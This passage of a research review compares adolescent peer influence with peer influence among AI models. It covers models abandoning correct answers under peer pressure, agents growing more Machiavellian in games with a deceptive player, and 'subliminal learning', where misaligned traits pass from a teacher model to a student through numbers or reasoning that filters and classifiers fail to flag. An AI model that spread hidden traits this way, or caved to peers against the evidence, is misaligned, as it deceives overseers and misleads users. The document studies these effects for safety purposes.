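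Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. The two models differed in how they scored words about achievement and relationships. This gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing, and it took about 100,000 pairs of answers to remove most of it. In a further test, 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between Alibaba's Qwen and either of the other two. A common influence can therefore make models more alike, but how alike they become depends on how they differed beforehand.

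Pretraining is harder to study this way because it is expensive to repeat. To measure how much model-written text on the web makes models alike, researchers could pretrain two copies of a model from the same initialization, one on ordinary web text and one on web text without model-written pages. They would repeat this with several developers' training methods and check whether the models trained without those pages were less alike. None of the similarity studies described here did this, so they cannot show how much of the resemblance between today's models comes from people's writing and how much from other models.

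## How peers sway judgments during an interaction

A teenager may drive faster with friends in the car and slow down after they get out. Researchers measure this influence by giving people the same task with and without company. The equivalent for an AI model is changing its answer after reading another model's message, while its weights stay the same.

### The driving game

Gardner and Steinberg (2005), in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, tested 306 people aged 13 to 16, 18 to 22, or 24 and older. They randomly assigned people within each age group to do the tasks alone or with two others of the same age. In one task, a computer game, players drove a car as far as they could along a course where a wall might appear without warning.

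*Peer Influences on Adolescent Decision Making* (Albert, Chein and Steinberg, 2013) reports that three age groups took similar risks in a driving game when they played alone. With peers in the room, the youngest group scored twice as high on an index of risky driving, the middle group scored about 50% higher, and the adults drove no differently. Neither selection nor common origin can explain this, since the players did not choose their company.

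Albert and colleagues think that the presence of peers makes immediate rewards more attractive to adolescents. In a later experiment with a second driving game, 18- and 19-year-olds ran more yellow lights when two peers were with them. They also more strongly preferred getting a reward sooner, but did no worse on a test of impulse control. The researchers then scanned adolescents' and adults' brains during the game. When adolescents knew that two peers were watching on a monitor, they took more risks and brain regions involved in valuing rewards became more active, but neither happened in adults.

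Later studies have found a weaker effect. *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022) combined 53 reports covering more than 5,000 participants. Being watched by peers increased risk-taking by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and the effect was significant only when the peers also expressed a liking for risk. In *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making* (2019), Defoe, Dubas and colleagues gave the yellow-light game to 327 Dutch pupils and found that the presence of peers had no overall effect. Boys and girls took equal risks alone, but boys took more than girls when they played with two classmates of the same sex. The test was flawed because the pupils who played "alone" sat at separate computers in a shared classroom, and only 79 of the 120 pupils in the peer groups finished.

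Adolescents may respond more to what their peers seem to want than to whether peers are present. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* cites driving studies in which adolescents took more risks only if they thought their passengers expected them to. *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* likewise found a larger effect when adolescents saw peers do something than when peers were only present or gave feedback.

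Advice from a peer also seems to affect people differently from a peer's presence. In a gambling experiment that Lorenz and Kray (2022) describe, a peer who encouraged risk swayed both adolescents and adults, while a peer who only watched swayed only the adolescents. The experiments on AI models use messages, so they are closer to advice than to presence.

### Conformity in adults

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for him, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Asch's participants were wrong on 36.8% of those trials. People who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time, according to the British Psychological Society's *The line between conformity and resistance*.

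Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 people and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid people for correct answers, the error rate fell to 25%. They also asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and 38% of answers conformed to the group's.

*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) reports that about 68% of answers on Asch's critical trials were still independent and that some participants never conformed.

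People may go along with a group to avoid standing out, or because they think so many others are probably right. An experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader review, suggests both reasons matter. Its 90 participants had to identify people they had seen in pictures, after two others had given the same wrong answer. Paying participants for correct answers roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. When people want to be right but can't tell for themselves, they have good reason to rely on others.

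*Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* (Knoll, Magis-Weinberg et al., 2015) used a design much like the one researchers now use with AI models. In the study, 563 people rated how risky everyday situations were, were told how teenagers or adults had rated the same situations, and then rated them again. All age groups moved toward the ratings they had seen, and younger people moved further. Most age groups were influenced more by adults than by teenagers, but young adolescents were influenced more by teenagers. *Neural correlates of social influence on risk perception during development* (Knoll, Gaule et al., 2020) tested girls aged 12 to 14 and women in their twenties. The girls again moved further, but both groups were influenced more by adults than by teenagers. The evidence that adolescents change their ratings more than adults do is therefore stronger than the evidence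 that they are influenced most by one another.

### One model reads another's answer

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured how much one dissenting message changes a model's judgment. Two models, the judge and the peer, each label the same short text and explain their choice. They might have to decide whether a statement is positive or negative, answer a common-sense question yes or no, or judge whether a remark is sarcastic. When their labels differ, the judge reads the peer's label and explanation alongside its own and decides again. The researchers repeated each step ten times because a model does not always give the same answer.

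The influence score measures how much the probability of the peer's label rises after the judge has read the peer's message. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the shift is as large as possible. If a judge never labels a remark sarcastic on its own, but does so in eight of ten tries after reading a message from a peer that did, the probability has risen by 0.8. Laustsen and colleagues combine the shifts across all the texts and correct for chance and for each model's general tendency to choose one label. A separate score measures backfiring, in which the judge becomes more likely to choose its own label.

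Most pairings of the larger models scored above 0.5, and many scored above 0.75. The results depended more on the judge than on the peer. Average susceptibility had a standard deviation of 0.19 across models and tasks, compared with 0.10 for average persuasiveness. As a judge, Google's Gemma 27B averaged 0.78 to 0.89, depending on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored only 0.28 as a judge on sarcasm, although it was a persuasive peer. Larger models were not consistently more persuasive when paired with a different model.

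Models that answered consistently on their own were no harder to sway. On sarcasm, Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten tries for 98% of the texts, yet it was swayed the most. The gpt-oss model gave inconsistent labels on 58% of the texts and was swayed the least. The correlation between certainty and susceptibility was 0.61, though this comes from only four models on three tasks.

Certainty here means only that a model gives the same answer each time. About half of the sarcasm texts belonged to each category, but Gemma gave one of the two labels to 92% of them every time. A model that almost always gives one label will look certain even if it has little basis for its choice, so it is not surprising that a single argument can change its answer.

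Backfiring occurred in about 15% of cases on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on sentiment. It was strongest in Alibaba's Qwen 72B and exceeded 40% for some pairings. A low influence score can therefore mean that some answers moved away from the peer's.

Harris predicted that learners follow their own kind, but these models showed no general tendency to do so. The gpt-oss model followed copies of itself more than it followed other models, while Meta's Llama 70B followed other models more. However, the experiment hardly tests her prediction, because it did not try to make the models identify with a group.

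### Whether peers help or mislead

The influence score does not measure whether peer influence makes a model more accurate. If two models disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them is right, so the judge may correct an error or introduce one by switching.

In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) counted gains and losses separately with a test called KAIROS. A model first answers multiple-choice questions alone. The test then puts it in a simulated quiz and shows it how other players answered earlier questions and how they answer the current one. The researchers script these players and can vary their number, whether they agree with the model now, and how often they agreed with it before.

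The test's two main measures are resistance, the share of originally correct answers that the model keeps, and utility, the share of originally wrong answers that it corrects. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right alone and then interacts with its peers. With a resistance of 90% it loses 8 of its correct answers, and with a utility of 30% it corrects 6 of its 20 wrong ones, so its score falls to 78.

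Song and colleagues found that models usually lost more correct answers than they gained. The design of the quiz partly explains this. When the model was right, one of the three kinds of scripted player repeated its answer and the other two gave wrong ones. When the model was wrong, only one kind gave the correct answer. Each player was therefore right about a third of the time, and a fairly accurate model will tend to do worse if it gives such players any weight. The result shows that poor advice swayed the models, but not that listening to competent peers would make them less accurate.

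Training was not a simple remedy. Reinforcement learning often raised the models' accuracy, but widened the gap between their results alone and in company.

### How a change in expressed values spreads

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measured how peers influence an agent's values, using 56 values from a standard psychological survey. The researchers wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each value. Before answering, the agent under test read the answers of five other agents, some of which the researchers had prompted to take an extreme position. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorsed the value.

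They summarize its response with a straight line:

y = βx + c

Here x is the average score of the answers the agent reads, and y is the score of its own answer. If β is 0.5, a two-point rise in the others' average raises the agent's own score by one point. Average β across the 56 values ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41 and Qwen3-8B at 0.56. In Qwen3-8B, true friendship and self-discipline were among the values that moved least, and preserving one's public image was among those that moved most.

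The coefficient β corresponds to b in the social multiplier. Researchers find b hard to measure in adolescents, but here they can set x themselves, so the reflection problem does not arise. However, the questions are short and hypothetical, and a model may express a value without acting on it.

The same number helps predict how far a change will spread. The researchers arranged agents in layers of five, with each agent reading all the answers from the layer before. They pushed only the first layer toward an extreme. If each layer passes on a share β of the change it receives, the share left after three more layers is β³. That is 94% for a β of 0.98, 21% for 0.59 and 2% for 0.28. The results for three values with these βs followed the same order. The change in the first value persisted from layer to layer, while the change in the third disappeared within a few rounds.

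The shape of the network also matters. *ValueFlow* defines system susceptibility as the average change in the final agents' scores divided by the size of the original push. If the researchers push one agent's score by 6 points and the final agents' scores change by 1.5 points on average, system susceptibility is 0.25. Susceptibility was higher when the final agents were easier to reach from the agent the researchers pushed.

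### Drift in social dilemma games

In those networks, the researchers pushed agents toward particular values. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) looked for drift during games between agents in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*. Three agents played five rounds of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. In each round they talked, then chose whether to cooperate. Two players who cooperated got 3 points each, but a player who betrayed a cooperator got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

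All the players had instructions to be competitive. In some games they were otherwise ordinary. In others, one player was also told to value the well-being of others, and another to win by any means, including deception. Before and after each game, the researchers gave an ordinary player yes-or-no questionnaires about its traits. For two of those traits, the table shows the change in the share of answers that matched the trait, in percentage points.

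| Model | Agreeableness, three ordinary players | Agreeableness, mixed players | Machiavellianism, three ordinary players | Machiavellianism, mixed players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17 | −32 | +6 | +36 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that models become more antisocial after play, especially with malicious opponents. This conclusion fits DeepSeek and Llama, but Qwen became less Machiavellian and gpt-oss hardly changed on either trait.

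DeepSeek and Llama also changed in games among ordinary players, where no player had been told to be malicious. Playing a competitive game may be enough to cause that change, so the extra change in mixed games is better evidence of peer influence. The extra change was 30 points (36 − 6) for Llama's Machiavellianism and 11 for DeepSeek's. The players answered the second questionnaire with the game still in their context, so the scores do not show whether the change would outlast the game.

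When the researchers reminded DeepSeek of its instructions at every turn, its Machiavellianism rose by 38 points. This may be because the instructions were to be competitive and included nothing about kindness. The rise disappeared when the researchers added statements that the model had agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people with respect.

### Naming games

Researchers use naming games to study how a group arrives at a convention when no one is in charge. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, ran one with 24 agents:

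1. Each agent has the same list of possible names for something, such as three meaningless five-letter strings. It also has a memory of the last 20 names it heard.
2. A program picks one agent at random as the speaker and another as the listener.
3. The speaker reads its memory and chooses a name.
4. The listener adds that name to its memory and drops the oldest one.
5. The program picks a new pair, and the game continues until the group agrees or time runs out.

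The agents are not told to agree or offered a reward for agreeing. If they are all copies of one model and start with empty memories, they still settle on one name, but which name depends on chance.

Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues had already found in 2025 that groups of language models could form conventions this way. The groups sometimes favoured one name even when agents tested alone showed no preference, and a committed minority could make the rest switch.

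Minegishi and colleagues made each group from equal numbers of three models from one family, and filled each model's memory with a different name. In all seven families they tested, the strongest model's name won most often. With only two models and two names, the stronger model's name won between 67% and 83% of games, depending on the family. When they instead mixed three models of similar size from different families, none had a clear advantage.

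Their explanation depends on how each model uses its memory. A speaker could choose names in proportion to how often it had heard them, so if 12 of the 20 names in its memory were the same, it would choose that name 60% of the time. Real models choose the majority name more often than that, and stronger models do so by a wider margin. A strong model therefore keeps using the name it already favors as a few others enter its memory, and weaker models hear that name repeatedly.

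The researchers describe the group with an equation from evolutionary game theory:

rate of change of xₖ = xₖ × (wₖxₖ − Σ wⱼxⱼ²)

Here xₖ is the share of answers that use name k, and wₖ is the strength of the model that introduced it. The sum is the average of wⱼxⱼ, weighted by each name's share. A name spreads if its wₖxₖ is above that average.

For three Gemma models, the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each name starts with a third of the answers, the average score is (3.44 + 3.19 + 2.52) / 9, or about 1.02. The strongest model's name spreads because its score of 3.44 / 3, or about 1.15, is above the average, while the weakest model's name declines because its score is only 0.84. The equation leaves out chance. Its predictions correlated at 0.65 with the round-to-round changes the researchers measured. The largest Gemma model won 78% of the games.

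This resembles Harris's majority filter, since a common name becomes more common and a rare one disappears, but the threshold is not necessarily half. With two names, the equation implies that name A spreads once its share exceeds w_B / (w_A + w_B). If the largest and smallest Gemma models kept the same strengths, the larger model's name would take over once its share exceeded 2.52 / 5.96, or about 42%.

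Other experiments also found different thresholds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked models about topics such as green energy and told them what percentage of their peers disagreed. Few answers changed until disagreement passed a certain point, and then many did. That point was above 70% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while GPT-4o mini changed its answers even when only a minority disagreed.

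### Agreement after debate

A group that settles on its early majority's answer will do so even when that answer is wrong. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. For comparison, other copies reconsidered their own answers the same number of times without seeing any other copy's. The researchers tested one model from each of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

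After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that began in disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% without communication. In shorter debates, when groups that started with a two-to-one split became unanimous, they adopted the majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

For two models, debate made the majority's answer about one percentage point more accurate than a simple vote at the start, with no clear gain for the third. But compared with separate reflection, debate raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points. By the formula for judges with correlated errors, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without debate.

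### Why models give way

A model draws on earlier parts of its text through a mechanism called attention. Batra and colleagues also blocked attention between a peer's message and everything after it. This removed the whole effect of the message in Llama and Gemma, but only 80% of it in Qwen, which has a second way of carrying information forward. The researchers can therefore trace how a message reaches an answer, but this alone does not explain why the model gives the message weight.

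An agent's written reasoning may not explain the change either. The researchers interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, after they had read their peers' messages but before they had written any reasoning. When made to answer immediately, Qwen agents gave their eventual new answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% for agents that changed their answers without reading peers' messages. The gap was smaller in Llama (52% and 35%) and similar in Gemma (49% and 13%). Much of the written reasoning may therefore justify a choice the model has already made.

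A model could be treating the message as evidence. In Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its final answer had more effect than the answer alone. The researchers also changed how they described the peer or labelled its message. The table gives the factor by which each change multiplied the probability of the answer in the message relative to the competing answer.

| Change | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
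| The peer has a strong track record instead of a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| The peer is a professor instead of a member of the public | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| The same text carries the label of the model's own earlier answer | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

A track record predicts whether someone is right better than a title does, and it had a larger effect in every model. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. *ValueFlow* gives some further support, since five differently worded answers moved an agent more than five nearly identical ones with about the same average score, as we would expect if varied answers seem more like independent opinions.

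But some models defer to peers more than the evidence justifies. Suppose a judge and an equally accurate peer disagree on a yes-or-no question. Each is equally likely to be right, so a judge that had been certain of its own answer should become about 50% confident in the peer's, which would give an influence score near 0.5. Gemma 27B's averages of 0.78 to 0.89 are well above this and would be justified only if its peers were considerably more accurate than it is.

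Trained agreeableness could explain the excess. Preference tuning made the Olmo model more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and a model that does this might also give way when another agent objects. For most of the values that *ValueFlow* tested, telling an agent to be open-minded also made it easier to sway, although the instruction did not make its peers' answers better evidence. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring one model's influence score before and after preference tuning.

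Neither explanation fits the naming game well, because no name is correct and no one objects to the speaker's choice. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that models in this game use in-context learning, which means they pick up a pattern in the text they read and continue it. A model might also infer that players should use the same name, even though the instructions don't say so. But continuing the pattern would be enough to produce a convention, even without any wish to belong.

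Models that respond to arguments and track records have something in common with both adolescents and adults, who also use other people's answers as evidence. The models are a weaker match for the kind of influence that seems special to adolescence. A watching friend can make a risk more rewarding to a teenager without giving any advice, whereas these models all received an opinion or a move in a game. A professor's title is also a poor substitute for popularity among classmates. A closer test would be to tell a model that admired or unpopular peers will see its choice, without giving their opinions, and check whether the choice changes.

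## How training on other models' outputs changes a model

Training on another model's outputs changes an agent's weights, so the effects can last beyond a single conversation, whereas reading a peer's message may change the agent's answer but leaves its weights the same. The closest human case is a friendship that leaves a teenager more delinquent years later, and psychologists have argued since the 1990s about how often that happens.

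### Deviancy training

For *Deviancy training in male adolescent friendships* (1996), the psychologist Thomas Dishion and colleagues filmed 186 boys aged 13 or 14 talking with their friends. They classified each topic as ordinary or rule-breaking, and recorded whether the listener laughed or paused. When both boys had been in trouble with the police, talk about rule-breaking and laughter tended to follow each other. In other pairs, laughter went with ordinary talk. Boys whose friends laughed at talk about rule-breaking reported larger increases in delinquency over the next two years, even after the researchers accounted for the boys' earlier delinquency.

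Dishion called this process deviancy training. *When Being Bad Feels Good*, a systematic review, traces his account to learning theories in which children imitate what they see and repeat what others reward. Developers train AI models in both ways. A student model can learn by imitating a teacher model's text or by being rewarded for answers that another model scores highly.

Dishion and colleagues did not assign the boys' friends, so selection could explain part of the result. A boy heading for more serious trouble may seek out friends who find misbehavior funny.

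If friends do train each other this way, programmes that bring troubled teenagers together could make them worse, as Harris expected. Dishion, Joan McCord and François Poulin argued in *When interventions harm* (1999) that this had happened in two experiments.

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study began in Massachusetts in 1939 and gave boys a counsellor for five and a half years on average. McCord traced 253 of these boys and their matched controls about thirty years after the programme ended. The same number of men in each group had a conviction. Among men with a criminal record, however, 78% of the treated group had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the controls. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) explains that most of the help was individual, but about half the boys also went to summer camp. Those who went more than once were more likely than their matched controls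 to turn out badly, by about ten to one, while a single visit made no difference. The counsellors decided who went, though, and may have picked boys who were already struggling.

In the other experiment, the Adolescent Transitions Program, teenagers who attended group sessions reported more smoking than controls, and their teachers later reported more problem behaviour. Breath tests also showed more smoking in the group-session teenagers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

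Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005), in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, re-examined these studies and found little support for the claim of harm. For example, the harm in the Cambridge-Somerville study did not appear when the programme ended or in a follow-up five to ten years later. They also analysed 66 studies of treatment for conduct problems. Treatments with a peer group had an average benefit of 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 for those without one, and were less likely to do harm. Of their 18 statistical tests, 17 did not support the idea that groups are harmful.

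Later research on the Cambridge-Somerville boys also weakened the case. McCord had found more early deaths among the treated men. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) traced the men 72 years after the programme. They reported in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* that the treated men's risk of death was 1.05 times that of the controls, a difference that chance could explain. This finding is not direct evidence about crime.

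Weiss and colleagues accept that deviancy training happens among friends, but argue that a treatment session adds little to the many hours that delinquent teenagers already spend together. Gottfredson's observations of after-school programmes at five middle schools fit this view. Other children responded approvingly to defiant or inappropriate behaviour 55% to 57% of the time in more structured activities and 69% to 76% of the time in looser ones. Yet children randomly assigned to the programme had no more conduct problems at the end of the year than those who were not.

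Group programmes may help some children and harm others. Lochman, Boxmeyer and colleagues (2021), in *Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention*, studied 360 aggressive ten-year-olds at 20 schools, half randomly assigned to offer a programme in groups and half to offer it individually. Over the next six years, substance use rose more slowly after individual sessions for children with poor self-control, and after group sessions for children with better self-control. Each child also received a different amount of adult attention in the two formats, so peers may not fully explain these results.

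Gottfredson wrote in 2010 that all the research on deviancy training had so far been correlational. She called for an experiment that would randomly vary how freely classmates and teachers could approve of deviant talk. Researchers can run the equivalent experiment on AI models because they decide what each copy of a model learns from.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested whether a student model picks up a teacher's traits from data that has nothing to do with them. The main experiment, which later appeared in *Nature*, works like this:

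1. The researchers tell a model that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. A program discards any answer that contains something other than numbers in the right format. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this removed between 23% and 38% of the data.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers that remain. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
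5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

As a control, they trained another copy on numbers from the original model without the owl instruction. The student named owls much more often than the control, and the same happened with other animals and with trees. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 10,000 number sequences per teacher. When the student was trained and tested with the model's standard instruction, which tells it that it is Qwen, training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When the instruction called it ChatGPT instead, the share reached 97.9%.

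Harmful traits can also pass from teacher to student in this way. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, write out its reasoning on maths problems. They trained a student only on reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and asked other models to classify the data, but neither method reliably detected the traits. A model given examples in its context, without training on them, could not reliably identify the trait either. An agent that only reads another agent's numbers is therefore unlikely to acquire that agent's traits from them.

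A student doesn't always acquire exactly the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training changed a student's preference for each of 30 related options, such as colours. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 tests, some other option gained more than the teacher's preferred option, and in 56% a closely related option did. Early in training, students shifted toward a group of similar options, and differences within the group emerged later. A test of only the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss much of what a student has learned.

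### Why a copy moves toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student model and its teacher started with the same weights, one small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher.

Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start with, and let f(θ, x) be the list of outputs that a model with weights θ gives for input x. The teacher's training, for example on liking owls, changes its weights by a small amount d. A small change in the weights changes the outputs roughly in proportion:

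f(θ₀ + d, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + J(x)d

Here J(x) is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student starts at θ₀ and trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start this difference is J(x)d, so the student's first step is:

s = η × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

The number η sets the size of the step, and J(x)ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the two changes point the same way, multiply their matching entries and add up the results, which gives their inner product:

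d · s = η × average of ‖J(x)d‖² ≥ 0

The inner product is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and a training step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the student trains on. It is zero only if, to this approximation, the teacher's training didn't change its outputs on those inputs.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can affect an unrelated answer. Suppose its output on a number task is a + b, its liking for owls is b, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises b to 1, which also raises its output on the number task to 1. The student trains only to match that output. Both weights affect the number task equally, so training raises each to 0.5, which also raises the student's liking for owls to 0.5.

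If the student starts with different weights, the difference between the two models' outputs also reflects every other difference between them. The student's table J(x) is different too, so the inner product is not guaranteed to be positive. Transfer could still happen, because the theorem shows only that a shared starting point is enough to move the student toward the teacher, not that one is necessary.

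The theorem covers a single small step, while real students take many steps and usually train on sampled text rather than on the teacher's full outputs. Moving toward the teacher overall also doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait. Cloud and colleagues therefore also tested the idea in a small network. The student learned to recognize handwritten digits from a teacher's outputs, although it trained on no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for naming them.

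### The dispute over what is needed

In the original experiments, numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, however, affected each other, and Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the two models probably sharing a starting point. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the claim to models whose base models are the same or behave alike.

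Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the effect is an artifact of a common shortcut in fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small correction to each table of weights:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here W₀ is the original table, α is a scaling factor, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product is the correction. Their width r, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, training at rank 8 adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

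The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. With the Qwen instruction, the rate of wolf mentions was 1% at rank 2, peaked at 50% at rank 32 and fell to 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Lawrence Feng's July reply, reports that the effect appears at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning if the learning rate and amount of data are right. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found it under full fine-tuning. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA.

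Nief and colleagues also report a finding that does not depend on this dispute. A student trained with the Qwen instruction mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 13% when tested with no instruction. For other animals, switching off the correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. This resembles Harris's claim that children learn separately how to behave in each setting, though here the setting is a line of text.

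Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need to be the same model. They used small models whose pretraining is public, mainly versions of Pythia with 160 million weights. Some versions started with the same random weights but were trained on the data in a different order, while others started with different random weights. For each combination, the researchers did many training runs with different settings and counted those in which the student's preference for the teacher's animal was higher than in any control run. The table gives the share of such runs and their median shift in percentage points. For the OLMo models, which have about a billion weights, "different data" means a different body of text.

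| Teacher and student | Pythia: share of runs | Pythia: median shift | OLMo: share of runs | OLMo: median shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same random start, different data or order | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different random start, same data and order | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is real, since in every row far more runs beat the controls than chance would allow, but it is usually much weaker. The medians overstate its strength because they exclude runs that did not beat the controls. The effect was occasionally large, reaching a maximum of 61 points for Pythia models with different random starts and data orders. Many of the strongest Pythia results between different models came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

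Researchers also disagree about what in the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher acts much like a random network when it generates the numbers, so only a student with nearly the same internal structure can recover the trait from the pattern. This would explain why shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in earlier studies.

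Tang and colleagues found a simpler way for a preference to pass from teacher to student in some models. They counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, these sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, so a student could apparently learn much of the preference just from which numbers were more common. In OLMo, they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the request, probably matters more there.

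### Good teachers and good students

Some models pass on traits well but acquire them poorly, and others do the reverse. Tang and colleagues found that swapping the teacher and the student could greatly change how much transferred, even between models of the same size and design.

To find out why, the researchers used versions of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. The Pythia version saved after 85,000 of 143,000 steps was a fairly good teacher for later versions but a poor student. The researchers could predict the transfer between any two versions fairly well by multiplying one number for the teacher by another for the student, then correcting for how close the versions were in training. In Pythia, this formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer.

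If either number is close to zero, little of the trait transfers. An experiment in which a model fails to teach a trait to its own copy may therefore be weak evidence of what it could teach other models, because the copy may simply learn poorly.

Similarly, when models sent each other messages, some were persuasive as peers but hard to sway as judges. Well-connected students in the anti-conflict experiment also had more effect on their schoolmates than other students did. But a popular teenager has influence because other people pay attention, while a student model trains equally on whatever data the developer supplies.

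### Distillation on the student's own text

In many newer training pipelines, the student writes the text and the teacher reacts to it. Developers call this on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues gave the student the first 64 tokens of an ordinary document and let it continue. At each position, the teacher supplied its own probabilities for the next token, and training moved the student's probabilities toward them by reducing this quantity:

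Σ p_S(v) × log(p_S(v) / p_T(v))

The sum covers every possible next token v, and p_S and p_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give it. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 80% and 20%, the sum is about 0.22. It is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

The teacher in this experiment had learned its preference for bears from invented documents that described them as the animal people love most. The researchers removed mentions of bears and related words from the student's training text, but the student's preference for bears still rose. A few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

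In this setting, a shared base model gave no consistent advantage. The preference passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs tested. In 13 of those pairs, a teacher made from a different base model had more effect than one made from the student's own base. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

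This kind of transfer is easier to explain than transfer through numbers. Even when the text never mentions bears, the teacher may give the word "bear" a higher probability than usual, and the student learns to do the same. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out animal names greatly reduced the effect. Some of the effect remained when the teacher and student were the same model, but almost none remained in one test with models of different sizes. Words related to the animal may still have been among the tokens, so even the remaining effect may not have come entirely from hidden signals.

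A teacher's answers also don't fully predict what it will pass on to a student. When the invented documents stated the preference for bears at the beginning instead of the end, the teacher's preference was about as strong, but it had much less effect on the student.

On-policy distillation is more like deviancy training than learning from numbers is, because the learner acts first and another party reacts. But the reaction is far more detailed than a laugh, since it gives the student a target probability for each alternative at every word.

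### Traits in ordinary text

Traits pass more easily between unrelated models when the training text is related in meaning to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a teacher model with a favourable view of a subject, such as Catholicism, New York City or Ronald Reagan, wrote normal-looking text. Students from other model families became more favourable to the same subject after training on that text. The teacher wrote the text in response to open-ended requests, so it could contain faint associations with the subject, and these associations are much the same across models trained on human writing. The transfer was not always exact. For example, training on text from a teacher that admired Stalin could make a student fond of Lenin instead.

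This kind of influence probably matters more for the question of peers than the number experiments do. Most of what models learn from one another is ordinary writing, and much of it openly expresses the writer's attitudes. Liu and colleagues' student models, for instance, picked up their teachers' political leanings from answers to exam questions and arithmetic. A developer can filter out explicit opinions, but filtering out every choice of example or emphasis that goes with them is much harder.

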